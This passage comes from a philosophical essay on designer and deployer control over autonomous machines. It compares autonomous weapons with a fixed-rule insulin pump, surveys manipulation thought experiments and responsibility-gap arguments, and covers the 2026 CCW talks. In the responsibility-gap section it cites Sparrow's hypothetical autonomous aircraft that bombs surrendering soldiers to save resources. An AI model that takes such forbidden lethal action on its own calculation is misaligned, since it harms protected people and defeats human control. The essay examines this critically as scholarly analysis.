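Wood adopts this distinction and says that the policy loop is what matters for meaningful human control. Welsh still wants people in both loops whenever the pace of combat allows, and treats anti-tank and naval mines as long-accepted exceptions. By that standard, the pump's engineer can't appeal to speed, because five minutes between doses is plenty of time for a person to check one. The engineer leaves the wearer out because people sleep, work and get tired of checking.

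Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, describes how much people do before a weapon leaves its launcher. In six phases, officers analyse the commander's goals, choose and approve targets, compare the available weapons, assign them, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results. Roorda attaches most importance to a "central decision" in the fifth phase, when officers plan and carry out the mission. This decision comes at the last moment when a person can still affect the direct violent results. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that a crew can reprogram in flight, it is the last chance to reprogram it. For a machine that searches an area for tanks, it is the launch, even though the machine fires later.

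Before that moment, the person must be convinced that the expected effects will be lawful and comply with orders. Roorda stresses that the law of war requires lawful results but does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. A limited weapon can therefore be lawful in a suitable place. If the commander is unsure, the staff can shrink the area, shorten the mission, gather more intelligence, seal off the surroundings or cancel. As a result, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one, because they find the sophisticated one harder to predict.

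Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, complained that people debating meaningful human control usually consider only the weapon and its operator during use. Roorda corrects this, but he describes what a careful staff does, and he admits that following such steps does not guarantee lawful conduct.

### Delegation as a way of gaining control

One can also argue that people sometimes gain control by handing a task over. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, distinguish the capacity of control from the activity of controlling. A guard who watches a bank's entrance all night while robbers tunnel in from below is busy controlling but has no real control. Someone who walks well has control of their steps without thinking about them. We often stop attending to a task because we have become better at it.

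They extend this to machines with the example of office lights that switch on when someone walks past. The staff no longer flip a switch, but they waste less electricity because the system makes up for their laziness and forgetfulness. The staff have outsourced the activity of controlling the lights and arguably have more control over their energy use than before. The pump could similarly give more control to a wearer whose blood sugar drops at night, if it responds faster and more steadily than the wearer could. The title of Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020) refers to the fact that people introduce new technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that it takes control away.

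On this view, the staff still control the lights only if they belong to some process that could reverse the decision to install them. If they voted for the lights and could vote them out, they have control even without an off switch. They have none if university administrators imposed the lights and will not listen to them, however well the lights work. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio are more cautious about weapons. They say a political leader who approves the use of autonomous drones and has no way to shut them down may be responsible for what the drones do, but may no longer control them.

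That conflicts with Wood's view that a weapon can remain under control when nobody can call it back. It also gives a different test for the engineer, which is whether they could still have the pumps changed or withdrawn. An engineer who never uses this power still passes, but one who has no say over the pumps after their release would fail even if every dose were perfect.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also name two dangers that make direct control preferable. The automatic routine may conflict with a person's wider goals, or an outsider may take it over and turn it against them. An insulin pump with a wireless connection, for example, might be vulnerable to such a takeover.

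### Extending a will and handing it over

Wood calls a machine "will-extending" when its user understands it well enough to use it reliably for a purpose the user has chosen. Suppose an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends an anti-tank weapon that can do so. The officer doesn't know which vehicles it will find, but each hit results from the officer's decision and matches it. If the officer uses the weapon at night, knowing that it may mistake a bulldozer for an armoured vehicle, and it hits a bulldozer, Wood still says the weapon was under control.

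Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" machines, to which people hand over their judgement. His main example is software that recommends targets for people to approve. These people see the recommendation before forming their own view, and they may trust the software more than themselves. He thinks an analyst who simply defers to the software does not meaningfully control anything.

Critics of autonomous weapons accept much of this. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. They also assume that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. So requiring someone to approve each attack is not enough for them either.

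Wood considers the objection that people who set up recommendation software also choose its settings in advance, much as a commander does with a weapon. He replies that someone who launches an unsupervised weapon has to think through the whole engagement first, knowing they will have no chance to correct it. But only a careful commander does this. A careless one could accept the factory settings, and a careful analyst could reject half of the software's recommendations. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether people take this care, so his distinction seems to fit ways of using a machine better than kinds of machine.

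A doctor who works out a patient's blood sugar target and enters it into an insulin pump is using the pump to carry out a decision, but if the doctor accepts the default target without thinking, the engineer who set it has made the decision. Engineers can expect many busy doctors to do this, so choosing the default is a bigger decision than it looks.

Wood excludes machines that keep learning while in use, because his argument assumes that people have ultimate control over the program. With an ordinary pump, the engineer fixes the dosing rule *f* before release. With a pump that learns, the rule in one week depends on the rule and the readings of the week before:

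*f*ₙ₊₁ = *L*(*f*ₙ, *g*ₙ)

The engineer wrote *L*, the learning procedure, and may have no idea what *f* looks like a year later.

Excluding machines that learn is sensible, but Wood's smart thermostat, which he says is under his control, seems to be one. Some limits also remain fixed when a machine learns. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot learn to reach a city fifty miles away, and a pump with a fixed maximum dose cannot learn to exceed it. It may be more accurate to say that learning reduces the engineer's control to whatever the fixed limits guarantee.

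### A designer who does not know the mission

Wood's argument is about deployers. The officer in his example knows the grid square, the time of the attack and what else is likely to be there. In the arithmetic above, the officer reduced P(*b*), the chance of meeting a bulldozer. Someone who only designs the weapon mostly affects P(*s* | *b*), the chance that it fires at a bulldozer it meets, and cannot know whether a buyer will use it on empty ground or beside a building site.

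Roorda lists five things that the person making the central decision needs to know about. If we treat the release of the pump as the engineer's central decision, the list shows how different the two people's positions are.

| What the person needs to know | Officer who launches an anti-tank weapon for an hour | Engineer who releases the pump |
|---|---|---|
| The situation at the time of the decision | Can study the area | Knows what wearers are like in general |
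| How the machine will work and what it will do | Depends on training and manuals | Knows this better than anyone |
| How the situation may change before the effect | One hour of possible changes | Years of them, including pregnancy, illness and new jobs |
| How accurate the information is | Can question or recheck reports | Can check the trial records, but not a future wearer's sensor |
| The legal and practical requirements | Orders and the law of war | Safety rules for medical devices |

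The engineer does best on the second row and worse on the first and third. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which sets out a framework for autonomous weapons, similarly argues that people can predict a weapon better if they understand it, understand its surroundings, and control the context in which they use it. A designer who knows only the machine has only the first of these advantages.

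It doesn't follow that a designer has no control. The officer's intention is general too, since the officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in D-14 rather than any particular one. The engineer likewise wants the pump to stop the insulin whenever any wearer's blood sugar falls dangerously. If a general intention is enough for the officer, it can't disqualify the engineer. The difference lies in how much each has examined of the situations their decision covers. The officer's decision covers one square for one night, while the engineer's covers every wearer for the life of the pump. Wood himself says that precautions must become more extensive as the distance in space and time between release and effect grows, so those for a pump that runs for years would have to be very extensive.

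A designer can also build in some of the limits that Wood expects of a deployer. The engineer could design the pump not to start until a doctor had entered the patient's age and weight and confirmed that the patient was not pregnant, and to stop after a year unless a doctor renewed the settings. The engineer still wouldn't know the patient, but could ensure that the pump ran only after a decision by someone who did.

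Without such measures, the tool argument supports only shared control, rather than control by the designer alone. Control is shared between an engineer who knows the pump and states its limits honestly, and a doctor who knows the patient and respects those limits. If the firm sold the same pump over the counter with no doctor involved, nobody except perhaps the wearer would be doing what the officer does in Wood's example.

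### Controlling a tool without controlling what happens

Wood accepts that his officer does not control outcomes. He compares the officer with a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing there is a small chance that civilians are inside. If the grenade kills a civilian, that is bad luck, but it does not show that the soldier lacked control over the grenade. Wood argues that almost every action risks unwanted results, so if controlling something required controlling its results, nobody would control anything.

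This argument is convincing about the word "control", but such control may not be enough for responsibility. Suppose two soldiers throw identical grenades into identical buildings, and a civilian dies in each. One soldier had watched the building all morning and had good reason to think that only enemy fighters were inside, while the other had not bothered to look. Both had the same control over the grenade, but most people would blame the second soldier much more. Control over the tool makes both of them answerable for the throw, but blame also depends on what they knew, what they could have found out and whether the risk was worth taking.

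Wood's discussion of the bulldozer case fits this. He attributes the strike to the officer partly because the officer knew it could happen. If the manufacturer had hidden the fact that the weapon could not recognise bulldozers, the officer would still have controlled the place and time, but it would be unfair to blame the officer for that kind of mistake. More of the responsibility would fall on the manufacturer, who had less control over the mission but knew about the defect.

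Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also allow responsibility to trace back to something a person controlled earlier, so the leader who approved the drones may be responsible for them without controlling them. Wood would probably say that the leader controlled the drones through the limits set at launch. On either account, the leader may have to answer for the drones. Similarly, whether the pump's engineer must answer for a bad dose may depend more on the engineer's earlier decisions and knowledge than on whether we call their relation to the pump "control".

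The appeal to bad luck is weaker for the engineer than for the soldier. A soldier who throws one grenade with a small chance of killing a civilian may reasonably hope that it won't kill one. The engineer with the one-in-ten-million pump can forecast roughly how many badly wrong doses it will give each year, and so can't attribute those errors to bad luck. The engineer has to be able to defend releasing the pump despite them, for instance by showing that wearers who choose their own doses make far more mistakes.

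### Control over each attack

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have for years defended the opposite view, that a person must control each attack separately. In a 2016 passage that Wood quotes, Human Rights Watch wrote that "[h]umans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations". It held that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this. According to Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the legal and ethical problems arise because the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The officer who sends a weapon into D-14 is such a user.

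Part of the worry is that facts change after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but is protected again once it goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon launched while the bus carried troops could still destroy it after the troops had left. A tank, by contrast, does not become a civilian object just because time passes. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to forbid any designed or used to target human beings.

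These proposals accept limits set in advance, without a person watching every strike, as long as the limits depend on facts unlikely to change before the weapon acts. The same test could apply to the pump. A maximum dose based on the patient's weight is fairly safe to set for months, because weight usually changes slowly. A limit based on whether the patient has eaten would be out of date within hours unless the pump could detect the meal.

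Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) find the Dutch approach to human control deeply problematic, especially where civilians are present, because it leaves a weapon unrestrained after people have deployed it. But they reject a single strict rule for all weapons, since milder control may be enough for some defences against incoming rockets and missiles, and for other weapons that operate in very limited surroundings.

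Wood replies that the strict standard would ban weapons that hardly anyone objects to. Many systems that protect ships and vehicles from missiles have to act too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Some ordinary weapons scatter several warheads, and the person firing them can't foresee the conditions each warhead will meet. If every warhead counted as an individual attack, these weapons would fail the standard too. Wood adds that in the law of war an "attack" can be a larger concerted operation, so control over an attack need not mean control over each strike. He calls the strict standard a "ban in disguise", although Human Rights Watch openly called for a ban.

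The argument from defensive systems is good but incomplete. People accept these weapons, but they might do so because an incoming missile has no rights, whether or not anyone controls the gun. Phalanx can also run with a person ready to abort, so it does not always operate without supervision. Still, Amoroso and Tamburrini say people have a milder form of control over such systems. If they are right, control does not always require supervision, and the dispute is about which surroundings are simple enough for supervision to be unnecessary.

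The two sides have moved closer on this. Wood quotes Heather Roff, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with Moyes, as saying in 2024 that meaningful human control was never an argument for "direct physical control over weapons systems". Roff said it concerns processes and rules that humans create and govern.

Apart from any concern about prediction, someone might think killing is so serious that a human being should judge whether each attack is justified, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Limits set in advance can't satisfy that demand, however good they are. But the demand is specific to killing, and hardly anyone thinks each insulin dose needs a separate moral judgement. For most machines, the case for having a person make each decision has to rest on what designers and deployers can't foresee.

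### National policies and the weapons talks

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must be understandable to trained operators, show them its status, and provide clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. A commander's judgement about when and where to launch could satisfy the directive, which is close to Wood's view.

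A group of government experts has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The group's *Rolling Text* (December 2025 draft) uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suspects that the group dropped "meaningful human control" because some states thought the term had become too political.

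In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the December draft text no longer required the effects of autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. By July, the draft again contained such requirements. In its August working paper, the ICRC called the draft's rules on testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful, and also urged states to keep the separate paragraph on human judgement and control. So the ICRC regards reliable design as a condition of control by the people who use a weapon, and does not offer it as a substitute for that control.

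The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. During the final session, Greece accepted a new wording of the paragraph on the human role, "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye asked the group to note its understanding that the text does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The group's chair explained at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the measures for reducing risk depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said that states should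 decide for themselves what form human control takes.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Three days earlier, the Red Cross had warned states in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. According to the legal news service JURIST, the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked the conference from authorising negotiations on a binding treaty, since decisions need consensus. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether to make it binding until the drafting is finished.

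## Thought experiments about designers who never intervene

People who want someone to be able to stop a machine assume that this power matters even when nobody uses it. Philosophers of action have explored this assumption through thought experiments in which one person stands by without acting, or makes something and then leaves it alone. Most of them wanted to know whether humans have free will, so they asked about the person being watched or made. We can also use these cases to learn about the watcher and the maker.

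### The driver who coasts downhill

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt thinks the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready and able to step in.

The example is part of a theory of what makes a movement an action. In a passage that Carter quotes, Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when it "is subject to adjustments which compensate for the effects of forces" that would otherwise interfere with it. But some purposive behaviour, such as the widening of our pupils when the light fades, is not action because we do not guide it.

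On this theory, the insulin pump is rather like the pupils of the eye. Its behaviour is purposive, because it compensates for meals and exercise, but the engineer who has gone home does not guide it. A defender of control by design could reply that an engineer chose how the pump compensates, whereas nobody chooses how their own pupils work.

To see what the driver's readiness to step in adds to Frankfurt's example, suppose someone has secretly cut the brakes and jammed the steering. The car rolls down the same road at the same speed, and the driver feels just as in charge, but is no longer guiding the car and is lucky that the road is straight. Now suppose an engineer surveys a hill, banks its bends, builds a car that will reach the bottom safely, and sends it off empty. Nobody can correct this car either, but it arrives safely because of the engineer's work, not by luck. Being ready to step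 in is one way to control something without acting on it, and Frankfurt's example gives no reason to think it is the only way.

### Standing by and never acting

Nine years earlier, Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his intentions. Black waits until Jones is about to decide, and does nothing unless he sees that Jones will decide to do something else, in which case he will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Black can predict the decision because, say, Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other.

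Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants. He could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt concludes that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, since "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence".

Frankfurt was interested in Jones, but Black more closely resembles a supervisor. Black's power over the action is as great as it could be, because the action will happen whatever Jones prefers. Yet Black contributes nothing to it. We may think badly of him for his plans, but it would be odd to say that he brought the action about. So someone can have a perfect power to intervene without bringing about what happens.

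In the article *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer used Frankfurt's examples to argue that responsibility need not require control. In a later book of the same name, he and Ravizza distinguished two kinds of control using the example of Sally, a learner driving a car with dual controls. She steers the car right. Her instructor is content with this, but would have made the car go right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally lacks what they call regulative control, the power to make the car go one way or another. She still has guidance control over the turn, which on their view is the kind that responsibility requires.

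This instructor, like Black, can ensure an outcome that happens anyway, whereas an instructor in an ordinary lesson can prevent one. If Sally steers towards a cyclist and the instructor could brake but does not, the cyclist gets hurt partly because the instructor did nothing, and we would blame the instructor. An unused power therefore matters when using it would have changed the outcome. A nurse watching an insulin pump could be at fault for failing to stop a bad dose, but the engineer who has left could not be at fault for that, although giving up the power to stop it may have been a mistake.

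A designer can build in a good deal of this power. Suppose the driving school replaces the instructor with a device that brakes automatically. Let π(*x*) be what a good instructor would do in situation *x*, and *h*(*x*) what the device does. The school can try to make

*h*(*x*) = π(*x*)

for every situation it thinks of. The two will differ in situations nobody thought of, such as a kite blowing across the windscreen, and in situations where the instructor would have changed their mind about the right response. Where they agree, it is hard to see how the instructor gives anyone more control over the car.

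Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's 1969 example and his 1978 theory are incompatible. One tension is over whether Jones guides his own action. If guiding an action means being able to correct its course, Jones does not guide his, because Black would block any correction. But the 1969 argument needs the action to be Jones's own. Other philosophers have extended the 1978 theory to passive, automatic and habitual actions, and *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds problems in their versions too. Basing a theory of control over machines on the mere power to intervene is risky, because philosophers still disagree about whether that power explains ordinary human action.

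### Machines too far away to steer

Daniel Dennett proposes in *Elbow Room* (1984) that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into any state in B's normal range that A wants it to be in. Someone flying a model aeroplane by radio controls it in this sense, because it climbs and turns when they want it to.

Dennett adds that a controller needs feedback. NASA cannot control a spacecraft that has wandered out of reach, even though sunlight reflected from the Earth still hits it and has some effect on it. Dennett was answering the worry that the distant past controls us if determinism is true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. He argued that the past causes what we do but does not control it, because no information about us can travel back to the past.

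By this standard, the engineer controls the design but not the running pump. While the pump was on the workbench, the engineer could make its dosing more cautious or more aggressive and check the result. If the engineer decides next year that all the doses should be lower, that decision will not change them.

People need feedback mainly because they are ignorant. An archer watches where the arrows fall to correct for the wind, but one who knew exactly what the wind would do could hit the target with the first arrow. A maker with perfect knowledge might therefore not need feedback at all.

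### Mele's goddess

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagines a designer who never intervenes. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out what will lead to it and assembles the atoms of a zygote, a fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, a sane and self-controlled man who deliberates well. Thirty years later he does what Diana planned, for reasons he finds convincing. In Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, the planned act is the theft of a wallet.

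Mele builds the following argument on the case:

1. Because of the way Diana made him, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. In a deterministic universe, there is no significant difference, as far as freedom and responsibility go, between Ernie's origin and anyone else's.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele does not commit himself to step 1, and Fischer rejects it in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. Fischer imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Fischer thinks these intentions are irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible. Kearns (2011) criticises four interpretations of Mele's argument in *Aborting the zygote argument*.

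Diana seems to control the theft, whatever we decide about Ernie. She chose it from everything that might have happened, and her choice caused it. Torek calls her a "clockwork goddess" who prefers to set things up and let them run. Anyone who agrees that she controls the theft must reject the claim that control always requires supervision.

Fischer's point about intentions also looks different if we consider the parents. Their plans may not affect Ernie's responsibility, but if those plans were certain to succeed, the parents would also be to blame for the theft. Patrick Todd argues that a manipulator like Diana has no standing to blame the person she manipulates, and that the best explanation is that determinism excludes responsibility. *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* argues that compatibilists have a better explanation. Plausibly, Diana cannot blame Ernie for the theft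 because she arranged it.

### Pereboom's four cases

In each of Derk Pereboom's four cases, from *Living without Free Will* (2001), a man called Plum reasons selfishly and decides to murder White. Only some of Plum's makers keep their power over him. Pereboom later revised the details, but the cases run roughly as follows.

| Case | What leads to Plum's selfish reasoning | When the makers act | Can they still step in just before the murder? |
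|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists manipulate his brain by something like radio | Around the time of his decision | Yes |
| 2 | Neuroscientists program him | At the start of his life | Not if they have since left him alone |
| 3 | His family and community train him strictly | During his childhood | Only as other people could |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic universe | There are no makers | There are no makers |

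Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next is enough to change this. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and that nobody is responsible if determinism is true.

The step from Case 1 to Case 2 matters most for judging the makers, because it replaces control by supervision with control by design. The neuroscientists in Case 1 are murderers who use Plum as their instrument. If those in Case 2 also knew that Plum would kill White, and programmed him for that purpose, they look just as guilty, even if they finished the work decades earlier and retired.

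According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that Plum can be responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1, where the manipulation is so direct that the mechanism behind the decision is not Plum's own. Plum's responsibility in Case 2 need not excuse the neuroscientists. Torek observes that when several people act together towards a goal, responsibility typically multiplies rather than divides, so Plum and the neuroscientists could all be fully responsible for the murder. Unlike Plum, an insulin pump can't be blamed, which leaves room for a responsibility gap.

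### Changing the maker one feature at a time

Diana has perfect foresight and a definite intention, and as a goddess she could presumably intervene later. The engineer differs from her in all three respects, so it helps to vary them one at a time.

Suppose that Diana loses all her powers an hour after she makes the zygote. The theft still happens exactly as she planned. It would be strange if she no longer controlled it just because she had lost a power that she was never going to use. But suppose she repents after twenty years. She could still prevent the theft if she had her powers, but now she can only wait for it. She controlled the theft when she made the zygote, but she has no control over it now. People who disagree about control by design may sometimes be thinking of different times, either when the maker made the thing or when the thing acted.

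In a variant of the case, Diana wants Ernie to pull a drowning child out of a river when he is twenty, and she foresees that he will steal a wallet ten years later. She does not aim at the theft, but she knowingly accepts it and has to answer for it. She has an excellent justification if every zygote that would grow into a rescuer would also grow into a thief, since a child's life matters more than a wallet, but a poor one if she could just as easily have made an honest rescuer.

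Finally, Waller (2014) describes a fertility specialist who knows as much as Diana but is so scatterbrained that the people she makes do what she intends only 5% of the time. When one of them does, some philosophers would say that her success was too lucky to count as an intentional action. For the same reason, it seems wrong to say that she controlled the result. Yet most of us would still blame her for the theft, because she wanted it, tried to bring it about and succeeded, just as someone who shoots at a person from a great distance and kills them by luck is still a murderer.

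So a maker who intends harm can be to blame for it even if they had very little control over it. The pump's engineer intends no harm, so any blame has to be based on what the engineer knew or should have checked.

Waller's main argument is about Ernie. It rejects step 2 of Mele's argument because Diana has an "effective intention", an intention that he steal which actually succeeds. In Waller's final principle, people deserve less blame for an act than they otherwise would if all of these are true:

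- Somebody else effectively intends that they do it.
- That other person brings it about by intervening.
- They did not deliberately get the other person to form the intention.

Waller added the condition about intervening because of cases like this one. Tom notices that a safe at work is open, knows that his colleague Sam will steal the cash, and leaves the safe open because he wants Sam to take it. Tom's secret wishes do not make Sam any less to blame.

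Waller counts making the zygote as intervening, so designers have already intervened by the time they go home. The principle concerns how much less blame the created person deserves, and it does not follow that the creator deserves that much more. Still, if Diana's planning is a reason to blame Ernie less, it is hard to deny that it is also a reason to blame Diana.

### Finding the source of an act

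Deery and Nahmias (2017), in *Defeating Manipulation Arguments*, also look for a difference between manipulated people and ordinary people in a deterministic universe. They argue that people are free and responsible with respect to an act only if its "causal source" lies in their own psychology. The causal source is the cause with the strongest connection to the act. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, separate the two ways in which Deery and Nahmias measure that strength:

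- **Range.** With the background conditions held fixed, the cause predicts the effect under a wide range of changes to the cause itself.
- **Stability.** The cause predicts the effect across a wide range of changes in the background conditions.

Tierney and Glick actually call the measure of range "reliability", but it has nothing to do with how rarely a system fails.

*Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* illustrates stability with a shot through the heart at close range. The shot would probably have killed the victim regardless of the weather or the victim's health or income. Dropping a sheet of paper from a tall building causes it to land at a particular spot in the street, but a slightly different breeze would have carried it somewhere else.

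Now suppose that Ernie's sister is due to phone him with exciting news just as he reaches the wallet. The call would distract an ordinary man, and he would walk past. Diana foresees the call and makes sure that Ernie switches off his phone earlier in the day. Her decision leads to the theft in more circumstances than his does, so Deery and Nahmias count her as the source.

They distinguish manipulators who stay "online", ready to step in again, from those who go "offline" after the first change. Either kind can be the source of the act. They also imagine that Zeus would have forced Diana to make the zygote if she had not chosen to. Because Zeus never has to act, he is not a cause of the theft and cannot be its source. They say the same about Black. On this test, a maker who acts once and leaves can be the source of an act, but someone who stands by and never uses their power to ensure it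 cannot.

Diana planned one particular theft, but most designers have no such plan. Suppose instead that she makes a thousand zygotes and wants the resulting people to be honest in general. She designs them well enough that 999 would return a lost wallet in almost any circumstances, but the other, Ernie, steals one.

Diana's choice is a stable cause of how honest the group is, but not of Ernie's theft, because a phone call at the right moment would have prevented the theft and she would have done nothing to bring it about some other way. According to Tierney and Glick, Deery and Nahmias accept that if Diana cannot ensure the theft, or perhaps does not even intend it, and her decision is therefore no longer the cause most strongly connected to it, she is not its source and the man she made can be responsible.

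The engineer is in much the same position. The choice of dosing rule is a stable cause of good blood sugar across many wearers, meals and nights. It is also a stable cause of the hundred or so badly wrong doses in every billion, since about as many would occur if other people wore the pumps. But it is not a stable cause of the bad dose at 3:05, which depended on the wearer rolling over onto the sensor. The engineer is therefore the source of the pump's overall record, including its error rate, but not of that one error.

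Tierney and Glick give good reasons to doubt that responsibility always lies with the person whose decision is the source of an outcome. In one of their cases, a mafia boss hires an assassin to poison an enemy. The boss's decision is the more stable cause, because a hired assassin will carry on through bad weather or a cold, and the boss can hire a replacement if the assassin fails. The assassin's decision has the wider range, because the enemy would still die if the assassin chose another method or another day. Which decision counts as the source depends on the measure, but surely both people can be responsible.

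In another case, a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole may be the more stable cause, but the driver is at fault. If a truck is also involved, its driver's behaviour may be the most stable cause even though that driver was alert and did nothing wrong. Tierney and Glick say that stability indicates, other things being equal, how we could most effectively have prevented the crash. Similarly, changing the pump's dosing rule may be the best way to reduce bad doses, even if the engineer did nothing wrong in writing it.

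### From a goddess to an engineer

If Diana controls the theft, her case alone shows that control does not always require supervision. Someone who thinks it does could reply that she only causes or guarantees the theft. But then they have to explain what else she would need to control it. It can't be a more reliable way of bringing about the theft, because the theft is already certain.

Such cases are much harder to use to show that a real designer has control, partly because we may be reacting to Diana's scheming. Deery and Nahmias cite experiments in which people were more likely to call a manipulator the cause of an act when she intended it than when she produced it unintentionally. If our sense that Diana is in charge comes partly from her intending the act, it won't carry over to an engineer who just wants the pump to work.

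Whether Ernie is responsible and whether Diana is responsible are also separate questions, so it is risky to apply verdicts about one to the other. Many philosophers explain Ernie's lack of responsibility by pointing to the manipulator, and *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* surveys the problems with such views. A typical objection is that a natural force, such as lightning, could have produced the same zygote. Ernie would then live the same life and steal the same wallet, so it seems odd that he should be more responsible for the theft than if Diana had made him. But the lightning case has no designer, so it does not help answer whether Diana is responsible.

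Diana and the engineer differ most in what they know. Torek points out that tiny differences can grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. To guarantee the theft, Diana would have to know the exact physical state of everything within thirty light years, since anything in that region could influence Ernie by the time he finds the wallet. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that even determinism would not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws of nature like ours. The engineer knows only the dosing rule and some test results, and is more like the Diana who made a thousand mostly honest people and could not say which would steal. Our intuitions about that Diana are much less firm.

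## Arguments that unforeseen harm escapes the designer's responsibility

The engineer cannot say in advance which wearer will get a bad dose, or when. Some philosophers think this kind of ignorance excuses the makers of certain machines, and that when such a machine harms somebody, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with how we ordinarily divide responsibility between makers and users. A manual gives users control of a machine by telling them what it will do, and responsibility passes to them with that control. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, since everyone knows how to use one. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle that works normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

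Matthias thinks this system breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. He imagines a lift that studies traffic and adjusts itself to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting leads to a large financial loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but cannot predict what it will do on a particular morning, because by then it has changed its own settings. The manufacturer also could not have removed every mistake before selling the lift, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

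Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*, which is not the Article 36 work with a similar title. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He argues that the commander is not responsible either, because he did not choose the target, and that the aircraft cannot be, because punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer.

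Together, they suggest the following argument:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over the act that caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The maker of a learning or autonomous machine did not control the particular act.
3. The maker could not have foreseen it.
4. Nobody else meets both conditions, and neither does the machine.
5. So nobody is responsible for the harm.

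Matthias thinks we cannot do without such machines and must find a new way to deal with the harm they cause. Sparrow thinks using them in war would be unethical, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. One of his reasons is that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

### How much of this applies to a fixed pump

Sparrow and Matthias were not thinking of machines like the engineer's pump, whose dosing rule stays the same after release. Sparrow treats existing autonomous weapons much like long-range artillery, where the commander accepts the risk that some shells will miss. Matthias says that programmers who write every line of a program can inspect and correct it, so they are responsible for anything it does wrong.

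| Premise | Machine that keeps learning | Pump with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| The maker did not control the act | The rule itself may have changed since release | The engineer fixed the rule but not the readings |
| The maker could not have foreseen the act | The maker would need to know the day's inputs and everything the machine had learned | The engineer could work out any dose from the readings, but does not have them |
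| Nobody else meets both conditions | Users cannot rely on the manual | Doctors and wearers can rely on the manual, if it is accurate |

Matthias is probably too hard on ordinary programmers. Suppose each dose depends on the last twelve readings, which cover an hour, and each reading can take 100 values. There are then

100¹² = 10²⁴

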